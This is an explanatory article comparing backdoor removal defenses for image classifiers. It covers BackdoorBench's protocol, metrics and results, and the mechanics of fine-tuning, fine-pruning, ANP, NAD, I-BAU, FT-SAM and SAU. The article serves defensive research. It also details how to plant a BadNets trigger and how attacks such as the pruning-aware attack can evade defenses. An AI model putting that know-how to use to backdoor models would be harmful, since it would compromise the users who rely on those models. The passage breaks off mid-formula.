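# Comparing backdoor removal defenses for image classifiers in unified benchmarks

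## What is being compared, and how does a benchmark run the comparison?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in the network during training. The network labels ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen label whenever an image carries a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. Backdoors are a danger because many people download datasets or finished models that nobody has verified, or pay an outside platform to do the training.

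A removal defense edits a trained model, called the victim model, to disable a backdoor. Papers also call this mitigation, purification or repair. Researchers have proposed many removal defenses, but they often test each one on only a few attacks, models and datasets, and against only a few earlier defenses, so the published figures are hard to compare.

Unified benchmarks run many defenses against many attacks under one protocol. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is one such benchmark, with public code and a public table of results. Wu, Chen and colleagues published an extended edition in 2024.

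### One backdoor in detail

The simplest attack in the benchmark is BadNets, the first published backdoor attack of this kind. It is often tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

Wu, Chen and colleagues give the exact steps of the attack in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. The attacker takes some of the training images and paints a pure white square, 3 by 3 pixels, in the lower right corner of each, covering 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker also changes the labels of these images to class 0, which is airplane. The network then trains as usual on the altered and unaltered images together, and learns both to recognize the ten classes and to associate the white square with airplane. It classifies a test photograph of a frog as "frog",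 but classifies the same photograph with the white square added as "airplane".

The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that the attacker altered. A ratio of 10% means that 5,000 of the 50,000 images were altered.

### What the defender has

The defender works on the victim model after training. They have its weights and can run it, retrain it or remove parts of it. They usually also have a small set of correctly labeled images without the trigger. They do not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target or which training images the attacker altered.

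The clean-data budget is the size of the trusted set. For defenses that fine-tune, meaning that they continue training the victim on clean images, BackdoorBench sets the budget at 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 images, or 250 per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but 100 classes, so 5% gives only 25 per class. Some papers state the budget per class instead of as a share of the training set, so readers need to convert between the two before comparing results.

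### The three raw measurements

Let f be the model, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target class, and x a test image whose true class is y. The benchmark measures three things:

- Clean accuracy (C-Acc): the share of trigger-free test images for which f(x) = y.
- Attack success rate (ASR): among test images with y ≠ t, the share for which f(T(x)) = t.
- Robust accuracy (R-Acc): among the same images, the share for which f(T(x)) = y. Some papers call this recovery accuracy.

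ASR leaves out images of the target class because a model that labels a triggered airplane "airplane" may simply be right.

For the BadNets victim described above, a PreAct-ResNet18 network trained at a 10% ratio, Wu and colleagues report a C-Acc of 91.32%, an ASR of 95.03% and an R-Acc of 4.67%. The same network reaches a C-Acc of 93.90% with normal training, so the attack lowers C-Acc by about two and a half points. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the airplane class. At the reported ASR and R-Acc, the network classifies about 8,553 of them as airplanes when the white square is added, labels about 420 correctly and assigns the remaining 27 or so to another wrong class.

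ASR and R-Acc cannot add up to more than 100%, since no image can receive both the target label and its correct label. They can add up to much less, because a defense may stop the trigger from producing the target label but still leave the model unable to classify triggered images correctly. Only R-Acc measures this failure.

ASR can also mislead when read without clean accuracy. In a small test on a vision transformer (a different family of network), Wu and colleagues applied a defense called anti-backdoor learning to a BadNets attack and measured an ASR of 0.00%, a C-Acc of 10.00% and an R-Acc of 11.11%. A model would produce these figures if it gave every image the same non-target label, so the attack failed only in a classifier that no longer worked. The extended edition adds composite scores that combine two of these measurements.

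### The attacks that recur

Eight attacks appear often in these comparisons. They differ in what the trigger looks like and how much the attacker controls. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker can alter only the training images and labels. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and can shape the trigger and the model's weights together.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls |
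|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch with a fixed pattern in a fixed place | Data |
| Blended | A second picture, mixed faintly into the whole image | Data |
| SIG | A sinusoidal signal laid over images of the target class, whose labels stay correct | Data |
| LF (low frequency) | A smooth perturbation, filtered to remove the high-frequency traces that expose many triggers | Data |
| SSBA | A text string that an auto-encoder hides in the image, with different pixel changes for each image | Data |
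| Input-Aware | A pattern that a generator network, trained together with the classifier, makes afresh for each image | Data and training |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | Data and training |
| BPP | A reduction of the image's color palette to fewer bits | Data and training |

The 2022 edition also includes the label-consistent attack (LC). Like SIG, it alters only images whose labels remain believable, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

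A backdoor's strength depends on the attack and the poisoning ratio. The figures below, from the same supplement, are for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 before any defense is applied.

| Poisoning ratio | Altered images | BadNets C-Acc | BadNets ASR | Blended C-Acc | Blended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% | 93.80% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% | 93.68% | 93.30% |
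| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% | 93.76% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% | 93.67% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% | 93.47% | 99.92% |

In the top row, at a ratio of 0.1%, the BadNets victim has practically no backdoor, so a defense that left the model untouched would still show an ASR of 1.23%. The same is true of SSBA, with an ASR of 1.62%. The choice of network can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet did not all plant a working backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, one of their five networks, at a ratio of 5%. The benchmark counts such cases like any others, including in averages, so a low ASR after defense means little without the ASR before it.

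### One run, from trigger to score

The unit of the benchmark is the attack-defense pair, which is one defense applied to one victim model in one setting. The steps for producing a pair with BadNets on CIFAR-10, from the instructions in the BackdoorBench code repository, are as follows.

1. A script draws the trigger. The user sets the image size to 32, the square size to 3, and the distance to the right and bottom edges to 0.
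2. The attack script selects training images at the chosen poisoning ratio, adds the square and changes the labels. It also prepares a triggered copy of the test set.
3. The script trains the victim model. On CIFAR-10, data-poisoning attacks share one recipe: 100 passes over the data in batches of 128, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Input-Aware and WaNet need their own schedules, because controlling the training is part of the attack.
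4. The script saves the victim model and the poisoned data in one folder.
5. The user starts a defense script and gives it the name of that folder. The defense loads the saved victim and tries to disable the backdoor.
6. The code measures C-Acc, ASR and R-Acc on the defended model.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) is a removal defense that removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. Wu and colleagues, for example, ran it on the 10% BadNets victim with a pruning threshold of 0.2, the value used throughout the 2022 edition. ASR fell from 95.03% to 8.09%, R-Acc rose from 4.67% to 83.27%, and C-Acc fell from 91.32% to 86.93%. These rates imply that about 728 of the 9,000 triggered images are still classified as airplanes and about 778 now receive some other wrong label. Whether this counts as a success depends on how much the loss of 4.4 points of clean accuracy matters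 to the reader.

### What the shared pipeline keeps constant

Because step 4 saves the victim, every defense can start from the same weights, face the same trigger at the same strength, and be scored on the same test images. In separate papers, each of these can differ. Two papers may both report results "against BadNets" but use different patch sizes, different poisoning ratios or networks of different quality. Any of these could cause a ten-point difference in ASR between their defenses.

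Hyperparameters (the settings that a method's user must choose, such as ANP's threshold) are harder to standardize. Wu and colleagues used the value recommended in the original paper where there was one. Otherwise they looked for a value that came close to the original paper's results in the same experimental setting, then kept it for all the others. They did not search for the best values for each method because a full search would need an enormous amount of computing, and because a real defender has no reliable rule for finding the best values either. The second reason is fair, but the results therefore describe each defense near its published settings, and a defense whose settings suit one dataset may look worse on another than it would after tuning.

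Some benchmark settings allow a defense to reduce clean accuracy. In the 2022 edition, for example, fine-pruning can remove neurons as long as clean accuracy falls by no more than 10% in relative terms. For the BadNets victim, that works out to a permitted drop from 91.32% to about 82% before the defense fine-tunes the pruned model. A user who could not accept that loss would set a tighter limit and might then see a higher ASR.

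The main results also come from a single random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. When Wu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments on poisoning ratio with five seeds, most results varied little, except those for Neural Cleanse. This defense tries to reconstruct a trigger to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and it tries to remove the backdoor only if it detects one. Detection was unstable across seeds, and ASR dropped a great deal when it succeeded but stayed high when it failed. A single-seed result for Neural Cleanse can therefore depend on luck.

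Wu and colleagues trained the victim models from scratch without the usual techniques for raising accuracy, so that the effects of attack and defense would be easier to see. As a result, some victims are weaker classifiers than most people would deploy. In the 2022 edition, EfficientNet-B3 reaches only 64.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 with no attack.

### The two editions of BackdoorBench

Both editions use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of everyday objects and animals). They also share the five poisoning ratios in the table above but differ in most other respects.

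| | 2022 edition | Extended edition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks evaluated | 8 | 12 |
| Defenses evaluated | 9 | 16 |
| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Pairs reported | 8,000 | 11,492 |
| Full grid, defenses only (arithmetic) | 7,200 | 15,360 |

The 2022 edition's figure of 8,000 pairs includes runs with no defense. It is the product of eight attacks, ten defense options (nine defenses plus "no defense"), five ratios, five networks and four datasets. Wu and colleagues write "up to" 8,000 at one point, which is more accurate because the supplement gives no VGG-19 results for ANP or decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD). ANP does not suit networks without batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals, and the VGG-19 in this edition has none. DBD was unstable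 on VGG-19. These two gaps alone account for 320 missing pairs (2 defenses × 8 attacks × 5 ratios × 4 datasets).

LC and SIG poison only images of the target class, so they cannot alter more images than that class contains. In CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the training set, which rules out poisoning ratios of 5% and 10%.

The extended edition reports 11,492 pairs, about three quarters of its full grid of 15,360. At least 3,868 cells are therefore empty, and more if the reported pairs include runs without a defense (arithmetic). The total does not show which cells are empty, but similar limits probably explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues note that three pruning methods, ANP, EP and BNP, use a network's batch normalization layers, which the standard ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 lack. Leaving out those three defenses on those two networks would account for 1,440 pairs (arithmetic).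 The gaps matter when comparing averages, because a defense with no results on the networks that suit it least is averaged over an easier set of cases than its competitors.

Only PreAct-ResNet18 appears unchanged in both editions, because the extended edition replaced plain VGG-19 with a version that has batch normalization. Comparisons across editions are therefore safest on PreAct-ResNet18.

The extended edition implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses but evaluates only 12 attacks and 16 defenses, so the two sets of counts are easy to confuse. Wu, Chen and colleagues published this edition in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025, again with 20 attacks, 32 defenses and 11,492 pairs. As of November 2025, the repository listed 28 methods for defense or detection and 16 attacks, leaving out Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman. According to the BackdoorBench website, its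 leaderboard will be updated continuously, so a figure taken from there needs a date and a version. The repository has separate links for versions 1.0 and 2.0.

### Which of the benchmarked methods are removal defenses

BackdoorBench covers the whole field of backdoor defense, and many of its 32 methods do not edit a trained model. Sorted by what they do, they fall into these groups:

| What the method does | What it works from | Methods |
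|---|---|---|
| Edits a trained model | The model, usually with some clean images | Fine-tuning (FT), fine-pruning (FP), neural attention distillation (NAD), Neural Cleanse (NC), ANP, I-BAU, CLP, BNP, MCR, FT-SAM, NPD, SAU, RNP |
| Edits a trained model with the help of the poisoned data | The model and the poisoned training set | D-BR, EP |
| Finds poisoned training images; some methods then retrain | The poisoned training set, in some cases with clean images or a model | Activation clustering (AC), spectral signatures (SS), SCAn, Beatrix, SPECTRE, AGPD, STRIP before training |
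| Changes the training itself | The poisoned training set and control of training | Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), DBD, D-ST |
| Screens or corrects inputs while the model is in use | The running model | STRIP at inference, TeCo, SentiNet, FREAK, SCALE-UP, NAB |
| Decides whether a model has a backdoor | The model | AEVA |

The benchmark's extended edition groups activation clustering and spectral signatures with fine-tuning as post-training defenses. This label can mislead, because the first two methods need a trained model to spot suspicious images but then discard those images and train a new model from scratch.

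Five of the nine defenses in the 2022 edition edit a trained model: FT, FP, NAD, NC and ANP. They account for 4,000 of the 8,000 pairs in the grid. The four methods that filter data or change training account for 3,200, and runs with no defense make up the other 800 (calculated).

Only the methods in the first group are compared on similar terms. Someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot use activation clustering or anti-backdoor learning, because both require the poisoned training set, which that person doesn't have. The methods also differ in how much computation they need. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning makes 100 passes over 2,500 images, whereas retraining makes 100 passes over nearly all of the 50,000, about twenty times the work. Even within the first group, the inputs differ slightly. CLP, a pruning method, uses only the model's weights, while most of the others need clean data.

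## How do the compared defenses try to remove a backdoor?

A removal defense relies on an assumption about how the backdoor differs from the rest of the network. Fine-pruning, for example, works if the backdoor occupies neurons that stay idle on ordinary images. I-BAU works if one small change, added to any image, has the same effect as the trigger. If the assumption is wrong, the defense may miss the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design a backdoor that violates it.

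Some notation covers all the methods. Let w be the victim's weights, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the defender's clean images with their correct labels. For an image x, the network gives each class y a probability p(y | x; w). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ(x, y; w) = −log p(y | x; w). It is near 0 when the correct label has a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The average over the clean images is

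L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w)

Training lowers the loss L in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which lists the slope of L with respect to each weight, to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces L.

"Neuron" is a loose term in this literature. In a convolutional network it usually means a channel, which is one filter of a layer together with the map of responses it produces across the image. Pruning a neuron means removing that channel.

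### Fine-tuning (FT)

Fine-tuning (FT) starts from the victim's weights and lowers the loss L(w) on the clean images. The loss has no term for the backdoor, but defenders hope that training on images without the trigger will weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 256 images and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.01 in a typical run on CIFAR-10.

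However, fine-tuning may hardly change the weights that matter to the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) points to neurons that are dormant on clean images, meaning that they output zero. Slightly changing the weights of such a neuron does not affect the loss L, so the gradient for those weights is zero and fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. A backdoor in dormant neurons therefore survives fine-tuning.

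Active neurons can stay nearly the same too. The victim already classifies clean images well, so L and its gradients are small from the start. Zhu and colleagues checked this on a PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor. FT with 5% of the training set lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears, which a defender can't compute without knowing the trigger. The gradients were small for all the neurons, and no larger for those most involved in the backdoor than for the others.

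Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate moves the weights further, which can weaken the backdoor more but also reduce clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned a different model backdoored with the Blended attack, using 500 clean images. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the final ASR from 47.17% to 10.20% and clean accuracy from 92.12% to 88.98%. The defender must choose the rate without knowing the ASR, since measuring it requires the trigger.

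### Fine-pruning (FP)

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task. They expected the backdoor to use neurons that stay dormant on clean images, and such neurons were clearly visible in the average activations of a backdoored face-recognition network.

The defense has four steps:

1. Run the clean images through the victim and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
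2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on the clean images falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean images.

Let hₖ(x) be the activation of neuron k on image x. The defender computes each neuron's average activation over n images, aₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ hₖ(xᵢ), and removes neurons in increasing order of aₖ. The last step adjusts the remaining weights to lower L(w). FP prunes only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behavior.

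Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so clean accuracy and the ASR stay the same. Next, they remove neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean images, and the ASR drops while clean accuracy holds. Finally, they remove neurons needed to classify clean images, and clean accuracy falls until it reaches the limit and pruning stops. The defender sees only clean accuracy and cannot tell when the second phase has ended, which is why the stopping rule uses clean accuracy and accepts some loss of it.

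### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues first proposed the pruning steps alone. They then asked whether an attacker could place clean and backdoor behavior on the same neurons, and built an attack that does so:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Prune its dormant neurons, as a defender would.
3. Retrain the smaller network on poisoned data. If it lacks the capacity to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, put a neuron back and train again.
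4. Put all the remaining pruned neurons back with their old weights, but lower their biases (the constant that each neuron adds to its input) so that they stay dormant.

The last step is necessary because the attacker must return a network of the agreed size. The defender removes the restored neurons first because they have the lowest activations, but the backdoor is in neurons that clean images also activate.

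The pruning-aware attack made pruning much less effective. In the speech-recognition test, a noise pattern added to a recording made the network misread spoken digits, with an attack success rate of 77%. Pruning alone reduced this to 13% and lowered clean accuracy by about 4%. Against the pruning-aware version, the same reduction lowered clean accuracy by 55%. In the face-recognition network, pruning eventually disabled the backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

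Fine-tuning counters this attack because clean images now activate the backdoor's neurons, so those neurons have nonzero gradients and their weights change. Pruning is still useful against an ordinary attack, where the backdoor is in dormant neurons, whose weights fine-tuning cannot change. Liu and colleagues therefore combined pruning with fine-tuning.

Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. On traffic signs, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 92.1% against the ordinary attack and 41.9% against the pruning-aware one, as the explanation predicts. (The sign attack counts any wrong label as a success, which makes it harder to stop.) On speech, however, fine-tuning left a lower ASR against the ordinary attack (43.5%) than against the pruning-aware one (52.0%). Sharing neurons with the clean task evidently does not guarantee that fine-tuning will erase a backdoor.

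To defeat FP, a backdoor must use neurons that clean images activate and survive the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might achieve this by supplying weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss that still contains the backdoor. Fine-tuning would then settle in that minimum and leave the backdoor in place. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and noted that enough noise would amount to training from scratch.

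FP may work poorly on a narrow network even if the attacker does not try to evade it. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that FP performed poorly on WRN-16-1, a small residual network. They suspected that the network's last convolutional layer has so few neurons that clean and backdoor functions share them.

### Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)

FP selects neurons by how little they respond. ANP selects them by how much damage they do when someone disturbs their weights. Wu and Wang multiply the incoming weights of neuron k by 1 + δₖ and its bias by 1 + ξₖ, where neither δₖ nor ξₖ may exceed a budget ε in size. The output of the neuron becomes

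hₖ = σ((1 + δₖ) wₖ·h + (1 + ξₖ) bₖ)

where h holds the outputs of the previous layer and σ is the activation function, which typically turns negative values into zero.

To see why this can expose a backdoor, suppose that a neuron has a weighted input of −1.0 and a bias of 0.9 on a clean image. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the weighted input can rise to −0.6 and the bias to 1.26, so the neuron outputs 0.66. If this neuron signals the presence of the trigger, the rest of the network receives that signal even though the image has no trigger.

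Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. For each network, they searched for the perturbation of all neurons that most increased the loss on clean images. Under the same limit on perturbation size, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class. The clean network mainly predicted a different class when it made errors.

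ANP turns the observation into a pruning rule. Each neuron gets a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. With N neurons and ⊙ for multiplication neuron by neuron, the objective is

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ᴺ of { α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ᴺ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation within the budget. The coefficient α balances the two terms. A neuron with a mask of 0 can regain at most a fraction ε of its original weights, so lowering the mask of a sensitive neuron limits the harm it can do.

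ANP starts every mask at 1. For each batch of clean images, the defender draws random perturbations, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, clips them to the budget, and then updates the masks to lower the objective. After the masks settle, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is at or below a threshold and resets the other masks to 1. ANP keeps the biases of pruned neurons to preserve clean accuracy, and it needs no fine-tuning afterward.

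Learning masks requires little data because there are few of them. By Wu and Wang's count, ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights.

Batch normalization cancels any factor that scales both the weights and bias of the preceding neuron, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs and masks the batch normalization layers' own scale and shift parameters instead. This probably explains the gap in BackdoorBench's VGG-19 results, although Wu and Wang also define the method for networks without batch normalization.

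ANP fails if the backdoor's neurons are no more sensitive than others, or if removing them would ruin clean accuracy. An attacker who controls training can try to cause both problems by tying the backdoor closely to the features that ordinary images use. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ANP fails against such attacks, which optimize the backdoor in the network's internal features. The paper proposes a rival method, but the weakness follows from ANP's assumption that backdoor neurons are more sensitive. The choice of threshold can also determine whether ANP succeeds.

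### Neural attention distillation (NAD)

NAD keeps every neuron and tries to change which parts of an image the network responds to. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a "teacher" network guides the training of a "student" network. The student is the victim, and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of it. Li and colleagues assume that fine-tuning has weakened the copy's response to the trigger, and that training the victim to match the copy's internal response patterns will weaken the response further.

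The pattern in question is an attention map. For a given layer, let Fᵢ be the map of responses in channel i. The attention map adds up their sizes at each position of the image:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|ᵖ

The power p controls how much more large responses count than small ones. At p = 1, a response of 3 counts three times as much as a response of 1, and at p = 2, the value used in the main experiments, it counts nine times as much. A layer with many channels yields a single map of where its activity is concentrated.

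Let Fₜ and Fₛ be the responses of the teacher and the student in layer l. The distance between them is

Dₗ(x) = ‖ A(Fₜ)/‖A(Fₜ)‖ − A(Fₛ)/‖A(Fₛ)‖ ‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Dividing each map by its length means that the comparison concerns the pattern and ignores the overall strength. The student then minimizes the average over the clean images of

ℓ(x, y; w) + β Σₗ Dₗ(x)

The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the victim on the clean images and freezes it as the teacher. The defender then trains the original victim on the same images with the combined loss, comparing attention maps after each main group of layers. In Li and colleagues' experiments this took ten passes over the data, with a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every two passes.

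NAD's weakness is its reliance on the teacher. The distance Dₗ compares the two networks only on clean images, so it doesn't directly measure how they respond to the trigger. If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the teacher, the student is trained to match a network that still has it. Backdoors that resist FT should therefore tend to resist NAD, and Zhu and colleagues found similar results for the two methods on CIFAR-10.

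Li and colleagues also set β to a different value for each attack, which a real defender could not do because they would not know which attack was used. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, found the method particularly sensitive to the attack and to data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and masking of images during training). Augmentation may remove some triggers by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that the black borders left by cropping can resemble the black-and-white patch of BadNets, so that fine-tuning trains the network on something like the trigger with correct labels.

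### I-BAU

The methods so far never try to find the trigger. I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, repeatedly searches for an image change that could act as one and trains the network to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues assume that the trigger is a pattern δ of limited size, and that adding the same δ to any image causes an error. Their objective is

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, w), where H(δ, w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; w)

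The inner part finds the single perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct labels across all the clean images. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep that loss low even when the perturbation is applied. The defender does not know the target class, so the search does not steer images toward a particular wrong label, and the number of target classes does not matter.

I-BAU's setup resembles adversarial training, a standard way of making networks resist small malicious changes to their inputs. But I-BAU looks for a single perturbation that works on all images, rather than a separate one for each.

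One way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding a universal perturbation and training the network on the perturbed images. Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times and found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and that results varied widely between runs. They trace the instability to two causes. First, existing algorithms build a universal perturbation by adding up perturbations for individual images, and these can cancel one another. Second, the alternation treats δ as fixed while the weights change, but the inner search has not found the true maximum and the loss is not convex, and both conditions are needed to justify this.

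I-BAU corrects for the second problem with the implicit hypergradient. When the weights change, the most harmful perturbation changes too, so the weights affect the loss both directly and through δ. Writing δ(w) for the perturbation that the inner search returns, and ψ(w) for the loss H(δ(w), w), the full gradient is

∇ψ(w) = ∂H/∂w + (dδ/dw)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the ordinary gradient with δ held fixed. In the second, dδ/dw describes how the perturbation would shift if the weights shifted. Differentiating through every step of the inner search to obtain it would take a lot of memory. The implicit function theorem gives it from the end point alone:

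dδ/dw = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂w

This formula is exact only where the inner search has converged, meaning ∂H/∂δ = 0. There, the second term of the hypergradient is zero, so the correction has no effect. The correction matters when the search stops early, but the formula is then approximate.

A toy example, with single numbers in place of images and weights, shows what the correction does. Let H = wδ − δ²/2, with w = 1. The best δ is 1, and the maximum is w²/2, so its slope with respect to w is 1. If the search stops early at δ = 0.6, the ordinary gradient is 0.6, which is too small. The correction has dδ/dw = 1 and ∂H/∂δ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it adds 0.4 and restores the true slope of 1. A real network's loss is not this simple, so the correction will not be exact.

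Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with δ = 0 and raise H by a fixed number of gradient steps, keeping δ within the size limit.
2. Estimate the correction term with a short iterative solver, so that the large matrix in the formula never has to be inverted outright.
3. Add the correction to the ordinary gradient.
4. Move the weights one step against the sum.

Zeng and colleagues assume in their convergence analysis that H is strongly convex in δ. Deep networks do not generally satisfy this assumption, so the support for the method is mostly experimental.

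I-BAU's assumption does not cover triggers that differ from image to image, such as those of Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet. I-BAU may still weaken these backdoors if some universal pattern happens to activate them, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that this is not guaranteed. Triggers larger than the limit C are also a problem. Zeng and colleagues reply that the defender can set a generous limit, because they saw no discernible effect on clean accuracy when C was large.

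### FT-SAM

FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that computes each step differently. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights. Across ten attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, the size of a neuron's weights correlated strongly with its response to the trigger. Plain fine-tuning barely changes these weights, so the researchers looked for a way to disturb large weights in particular.

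They adapted sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. The objective is

min over w of max over δ of L(w + δ), subject to Σⱼ (δⱼ/wⱼ)² ≤ ρ²

Here δ is a change to the weights, not to the image. The constraint measures each change relative to the size of its weight, so a large weight may change more than a small one. The radius ρ limits the total change.

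The inner maximum has a simple approximate solution. Let gⱼ be the slope of L with respect to weight wⱼ. For small changes, L rises by about Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, and the largest rise that the constraint allows comes from

δⱼ = ρ wⱼ² gⱼ / √(Σₖ wₖ² gₖ²)

The numerator contains the square of the weight, so at the same slope a large weight moves much farther than a small one. For example, a weight of 2 moves 400 times as far as a weight of 0.1.

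For each batch, the defender computes g at the current weights and works out δ. The defender then computes the gradient again at the displaced point w + δ and uses it to update the original weights:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + δ)

where η is the learning rate. The displacement itself is temporary. It supplies a point where clean images are no longer so well fitted, and where the gradient is therefore larger. Each update needs two gradient calculations, so a pass over the data takes roughly twice as long as with FT.

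Zhu and colleagues found that, under this procedure, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had the largest gradients and large weights shrank most. The network then relied more evenly on all its neurons. They used PreAct-ResNet18 and set ρ to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB.

FT-SAM and ANP both perturb the network's weights. ANP perturbs whole neurons to find which ones to delete, while FT-SAM perturbs individual weights to get a more useful gradient. Because FT-SAM deletes nothing, it doesn't need a particular kind of layer or a pruning threshold.

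An attacker could try to keep the backdoor's weights small, for example by spreading the backdoor over many neurons, and FT-SAM would then no longer be able to single them out by size. The formula for δⱼ also implies that FT-SAM does not displace the weights of neurons that stay completely dormant on clean images, however large those weights are, because the neurons' slopes are zero. These weights would change only if displacements elsewhere in the network made the neurons respond. ANP can avoid this problem because it starts from random perturbations, which may activate a dormant neuron before the gradient is computed.

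### Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU)

Like I-BAU, SAU trains the network on harmful image changes, but it looks for a separate change for each image and keeps only the changes relevant to the backdoor. An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a network misclassify it. Wei and colleagues observe that a triggered image is an adversarial example for the victim network. If the backdoor survives the defense, the defended network misclassifies the same triggered image into the same class. They call an image that both networks misclassify into the same class a shared adversarial example.

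Other adversarial examples matter less for removing the backdoor. Some mislead the defended network but not the victim, and others mislead the two networks into different classes. Neither kind can be a triggered image on which the original backdoor still works in both networks. Ordinary adversarial training trains against all adversarial examples, including those unrelated to the backdoor, and reduces clean accuracy.

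Wei and colleagues express this as a chain of bounds. Suppose that every trigger stays within the allowed size. Then

backdoor risk ≤ shared risk ≤ adversarial risk

The backdoor risk is the share of non-target images that the trigger sends to the target class. The adversarial risk is the share of those images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change. A third quantity, between these two, counts only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger worked in the victim, and all adversarial examples for the rest. It bounds the backdoor risk more tightly than the adversarial risk does, so lowering it should reduce accuracy less for the same protection. The defender does not know which images the trigger works on, so Wei and colleagues assume that it works on nearly all of them, since most victims have a high ASR, and count only shared examples.

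The defender keeps a frozen copy of the victim model, with weights w₀, and trains another copy with weights w. Each training round has an attack step and a repair step.

In the attack step, the defender looks for a change δᵢ to each clean image xᵢ that maximizes

(λ₃/2) [ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w) + ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w₀)] − λ₄ JS(p(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), p(xᵢ + δᵢ; w₀))

The bracketed term grows as both networks' predictions move away from the correct label. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Subtracting it favors image changes for which the two networks make similar predictions. Wei and colleagues take five gradient steps and change each pixel value by at most 0.2.

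In the repair step, let ỹᵢ be the label that the frozen victim gives to the changed image. The defender updates w to minimize the average of

λ₁ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; w) − λ₂ log(1 − p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ; w))

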